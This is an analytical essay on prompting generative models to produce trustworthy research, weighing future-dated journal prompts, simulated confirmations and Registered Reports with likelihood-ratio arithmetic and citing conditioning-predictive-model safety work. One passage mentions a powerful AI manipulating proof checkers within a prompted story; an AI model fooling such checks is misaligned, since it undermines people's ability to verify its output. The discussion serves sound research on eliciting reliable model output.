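One reply is that a prompt could ask for a breakthrough that lasted. Scientists announce many breakthroughs that later fail. If a paper is still respected decades afterwards, other people have probably tried to use, repeat or refute it, and it has held up.

A prompt headed "*Nature*, 2050" describes a paper on the day it appears, when hardly anybody has checked it, so it doesn't use hindsight. A journal in 2050 may also favour surprising results as much as one does today. To use hindsight, the prompt has to describe a later document, such as a 2080 textbook that reprints the 2050 paper.

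Jermyn describes an extreme version in *Conditioning Generative Models*. The prompt describes a world that bans research into more capable AI in the year 2000 and spends 2% of its income on the alignment problem for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers claim to have solved the problem and write a textbook. Other researchers and proof-checking machines spend another hundred years checking it and confirm that it is right. The prompt asks for the textbook's contents only after this confirmation. Jermyn separates the claim from the checking because researchers who claim success may just be confused.

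In the earlier example, 5 of the 25 solutions announced in 2050 were genuine. Suppose 90% of the genuine ones are still respected in 2080, along with 5% of the false ones. That leaves 4.5 genuine papers and one false one, so a surviving paper has about an 82% chance of being genuine, compared with 20% for a newly announced one.

The share depends heavily on how well the field weeds out its mistakes. If half of the false solutions were still respected in 2080, it would be 31%. Doubtful claims can last for years, as ego depletion did. A result's survival is good evidence that it is true when people rely on it and would notice if it failed, as with a drug in daily use, but weaker evidence when people mainly cite it.

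Fiction is a more serious problem for the reply, because an invented breakthrough never has to stand up to testing. An author who makes up a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2050 can just as easily make up a Nobel Prize and thirty years of successful treatment. So asking for a lasting breakthrough removes most of the false papers that a real 2050 would produce, but it may remove very little of the fiction.

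If the model gives the future date a 10% chance of being authentic, then out of every 1,000 documents that announce a solution in 2050, 100 are authentic and 900 are fiction. Of the authentic ones, 20 are genuine solutions and 80 are false. Adding hindsight to the prompt keeps 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. If half of the fictional documents also describe a breakthrough that lasted, 450 of them remain, and the share of genuine solutions is 18 out of 472, or 3.8%. If all 900 do, the share is 18 out of 922, or just under 2%, which is no better than the prompt without hindsight. A model is also less likely to treat a date of 2080 or 4100 as authentic than a date of 2050.

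Jermyn's proposal avoids this by assuming that the model stays accurate whatever premise the prompt contains. The hundred years of checking described in the prompt would then favour correct textbooks. If the model is weaker, the checking is still only described in the prompt, and nobody has checked the text the model writes.

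## Prompts that favour truth over prestige

An addition to a prompt helps to the extent that it would accompany true findings more often than false ones. If both kinds would come with it equally often, it changes nothing, however impressive it sounds. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(condition | genuine) / P(condition | not genuine)

Multiplying the odds that a claim is genuine by this ratio gives the new odds. The claimed solution from 2050 had a 2% chance of being genuine, or odds of 1 to 49. If the prompt adds a confirmation that is 100 times more likely for genuine solutions than for others, the odds become 100 to 49, and the chance rises to 100/149, or about 67%.

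A famous journal's name can have a ratio below 1. The choosy journal in the earlier arithmetic published 12.8 of the 336 true positive results and 4 of the 29 false ones, a ratio of about 0.28. Among surprising results, the ratio was 1 because the journal accepted true and false ones equally often. A famous name should therefore do less harm when the prompt already fixes the question, as the magnesium title does, than when it asks for "a paper in *Nature*" and the model has to choose a question that suits the journal.

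### Confirmations inside the prompt

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making a prompt look less like fiction by adding technical analyses from other sources, reports from reliable news outlets, and cryptographically signed statements by researchers who accept the solution. In the real world, each of these would be much more likely to exist if the solution were genuine. But in a prompt, the user writes them, and a novelist could write them too.

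The earlier example had 1,000 documents announcing a solution in 2050, of which 20 were genuine, 80 were sincere but wrong, and 900 were fiction. If a confirmation appears with 90% of the genuine solutions and 0.9% of the sincere mistakes, how much it helps depends almost entirely on how often it appears in the fiction.

| Share of fiction that includes the confirmation | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the solution is genuine |
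|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 100 | 67% |
| 10% | 9.7 | 17% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2% |

More confirmations of the same kind may not help. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn proposes a prompt in which Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three machine proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. Suppose a real reviewer approves a genuine solution 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, while every reviewer approves in half of the fictional documents. One approval raises the chance of a genuine solution from 2% to 3.4%. Seven approvals out of seven lower it to 0.9%, because seven real reviewers would all approve even a genuine solution only about a fifth of the time.

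Unanimous support can make a hypothesis less likely if a single fault could have affected all the evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. A fictional document has such a fault because one author writes all the reviews.

A mixed verdict might therefore work better in a prompt. If five of the seven reviewers approve and two don't, and only 2% of the fiction includes such a split, the chance of a genuine solution is about 23%. (This would stop working if people who write prompts and stories took it up as a trick.)

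A different problem with signed statements is that a user can't sign for a researcher who has never seen the solution. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, so the prompt must either contain a fake signature or have none. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out whatever is impossible to fake and letting the model fill the gap, though they note that the gap could be a clue that the text is a prompt.

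Jermyn worried that a powerful AI could have manipulated the checkers in the story. He proposes asking Alice for some of her proofs and checking them in reality, which also helps if the model is writing fiction. He also suggests generating several versions of a document from slightly different prompts and comparing them. Disagreements would reveal some errors, but agreement could just mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

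### Registered Reports

Another option is to ask for a document that the selection filter affects less, such as a Registered Report. A journal accepts these based on the research plan, before anyone knows the results, and promises to publish as long as the researchers keep to the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

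In the comparison mentioned earlier, from *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of standard psychology papers. They considered less publication bias in Registered Reports a plausible reason for the gap, but the two groups could also have differed in journal or topic.

*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) dealt with much of this problem by pairing each Registered Report with standard papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in a standard paper. The gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, though O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis in each paper instead of only the first. The journal's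 impact factor was not significantly related to whether the data supported the hypotheses. So the words "Registered Report" could give a predictor more information about the result than the journal's name.

For the drug with a 30% chance of working, a predictor imitating the selective journal wrote a success about 95% of the time. If it imitated Registered Reports perfectly, it would write one 27.5% of the time, which is how often such trials really come out positive. Each report would still be a fabricated finding. But the share of successes among many samples would now reveal what the model had learned about the drug. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the chance that the drug works is

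(0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30

This is a roundabout way to get a number the user could have asked for, and it assumes that the model has learned how Registered Reports differ from other papers. The format is new and still uncommon, so the training text contains far fewer examples of it. If researchers tend to use it for ideas they doubt, a good predictor will also reproduce their pessimism. No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding "Registered Report" to a prompt changes the findings a model writes.

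The first stage of a Registered Report may be more useful than the finished paper. It contains the introduction, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, but no results, so a model can write all of it without inventing data.

### Asking for a forecast or for objections

Asking how likely the drug is to work avoids the journal's filter, as long as the model can give a sensible probability. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They used thousands of biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug reduces a particular gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. They gave the models up to 16 results from related experiments and asked for the probability that each hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give an average squared gap of 0.25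 between forecast and outcome.

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored no better than that, although they gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time. Their probabilities were generally too low, whereas one would expect models trained on a literature full of successes to give probabilities that were too high. But the even split between true and false hypotheses was artificial, and low probabilities may be more sensible where most hypotheses fail. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate, but the models became worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

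The models also overreacted to evidence. Igoe and colleagues worked out the likelihood ratio implied by each change in a model's forecast and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A model that overreacts by a factor of two on their logarithmic scale treats a likelihood ratio of 10 as if it were 100, so it would raise the 2% claim to 67% when the evidence justified only 17%.

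Training helped a great deal. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with *proper scoring rules*, penalties that are lowest on average when a forecaster states the true chance. The best version scored 0.177 and ranked true hypotheses above false ones 82% of the time. Pre-training also uses a proper scoring rule, but applies it to predicting text. Igoe and colleagues applied theirs to predicting the recorded results of experiments, so the training rewarded knowledge of the biology instead of knowledge of how people write papers.

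Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *SciPredict* that models were poor judges of their own predictions. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got 14–26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result couldn't be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence. However, they did better on questions the experts had rated as predictable, so an expert could judge when to rely on a model's answer better than the model could.

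A user can also ask for reasons to doubt a claim. The models that rated cancer treatments too generously were less easily misled when a prompt made them look for spin first. But a fluent model can produce objections to any claim, so a list of objections is useful only if those to false claims are stronger than those to true ones. Judging their strength usually takes some expertise.

### What a prompt cannot add

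These prompts can only change how the model uses what it has already learned, because they give it no new observations of the world. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

Sehwag and colleagues compared two ways of adding background information to a question. Facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but accuracy usually fell when the models wrote the background themselves. Part of the benefit of the experts' facts came from those the models had already learned, so a prompt can bring out information that a model would otherwise not use.

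Users can also paste in real results the model has never seen. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes testing whether adding records of failed trials would improve forecasts of other trials, and predicts that adding only records of successful trials would make the forecasts worse.

Some claims, though, can be checked from the text alone, without new observations. A famous example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches the space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, and another polynomial map reverses it.

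In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + uy²(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z), where u = 1 + xy

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the first point, every term is zero except u³z, which is −1/4. At the second, u is −1/2, the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two coordinates are zero.

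The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish. The map has degree seven, and a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 numbers to adjust. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

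The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was credible without a journal's name. Alpöge announced it in a casual social media post, which gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement. A false counterexample would have failed this check, so the likelihood ratio is enormous and the claim's prior plausibility hardly matters.

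Asking a model for its opinion was less reliable. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude a day or two later whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This was reasonable, since its training data ended before the discovery, but a user who relied on the answer would have rejected a correct counterexample that a few minutes of algebra could confirm.

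A generated magnesium trial can't be checked the way a counterexample can. A reader can notice that the percentages don't add up, but consistent numbers may still be wrong about magnesium. A computer can find one true counterexample among a thousand false ones, but finding out which of a thousand generated trials is right would still require recruiting volunteers and running a real trial.

However, a model can help decide which experiment to run. Igoe and colleagues hid the results of 16 related experiments and had each system choose one to reveal. They measured how much the result reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis, in bits (one bit settles an even yes-or-no question). Random choices gained 0.023 bits, and the best model that named an experiment directly gained 0.062. The best method used their trained forecaster to calculate how much each possible result would change its forecast,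 and gained 0.155. The trained forecaster did no better than the other models when asked to name an experiment directly, so the gain depended on the calculation.

### When a famous name is worth keeping

The best argument for naming a prestigious source in the prompt is that it may make the model write like a more capable researcher. The label "ARC Technical Report" may have done this in the test by Hubinger and colleagues, although the printed output only got as far as promising a solution. Naming a leading medical journal might similarly make a model describe a larger trial, a better comparison group and a more careful analysis. If the model has relevant knowledge that it wouldn't use when imitating a student essay, a prestigious label could improve the content as well as the prose.

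That benefit outweighs the drawback when someone can easily check the output, as with a proof, a program or an explicit counterexample. A prompt that invokes prestige and produces one good answer in a hundred may then be better than a modest prompt that produces none, because checking removes the other 99. A famous name also does little harm in a request for a study design, because a design has no results to exaggerate.

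A user who can't check an empirical finding gets the exaggeration along with the competence and can't tell them apart. More careful writing may even make this worse, because it makes an invented result more convincing. The problem is probably greatest when the prompt also asks for a breakthrough, since that selects for a striking claim a second time.

Users may be able to get rigorous output without naming a prestigious journal. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and no lower for novelty or creativity. A prompt can ask for this rigour directly by requesting a justified sample size, an analysis fixed in advance and a description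 of what result would count against the hypothesis. If a journal's name helps mainly because it suggests these features, asking for them should give much of the benefit with less pull towards striking results.
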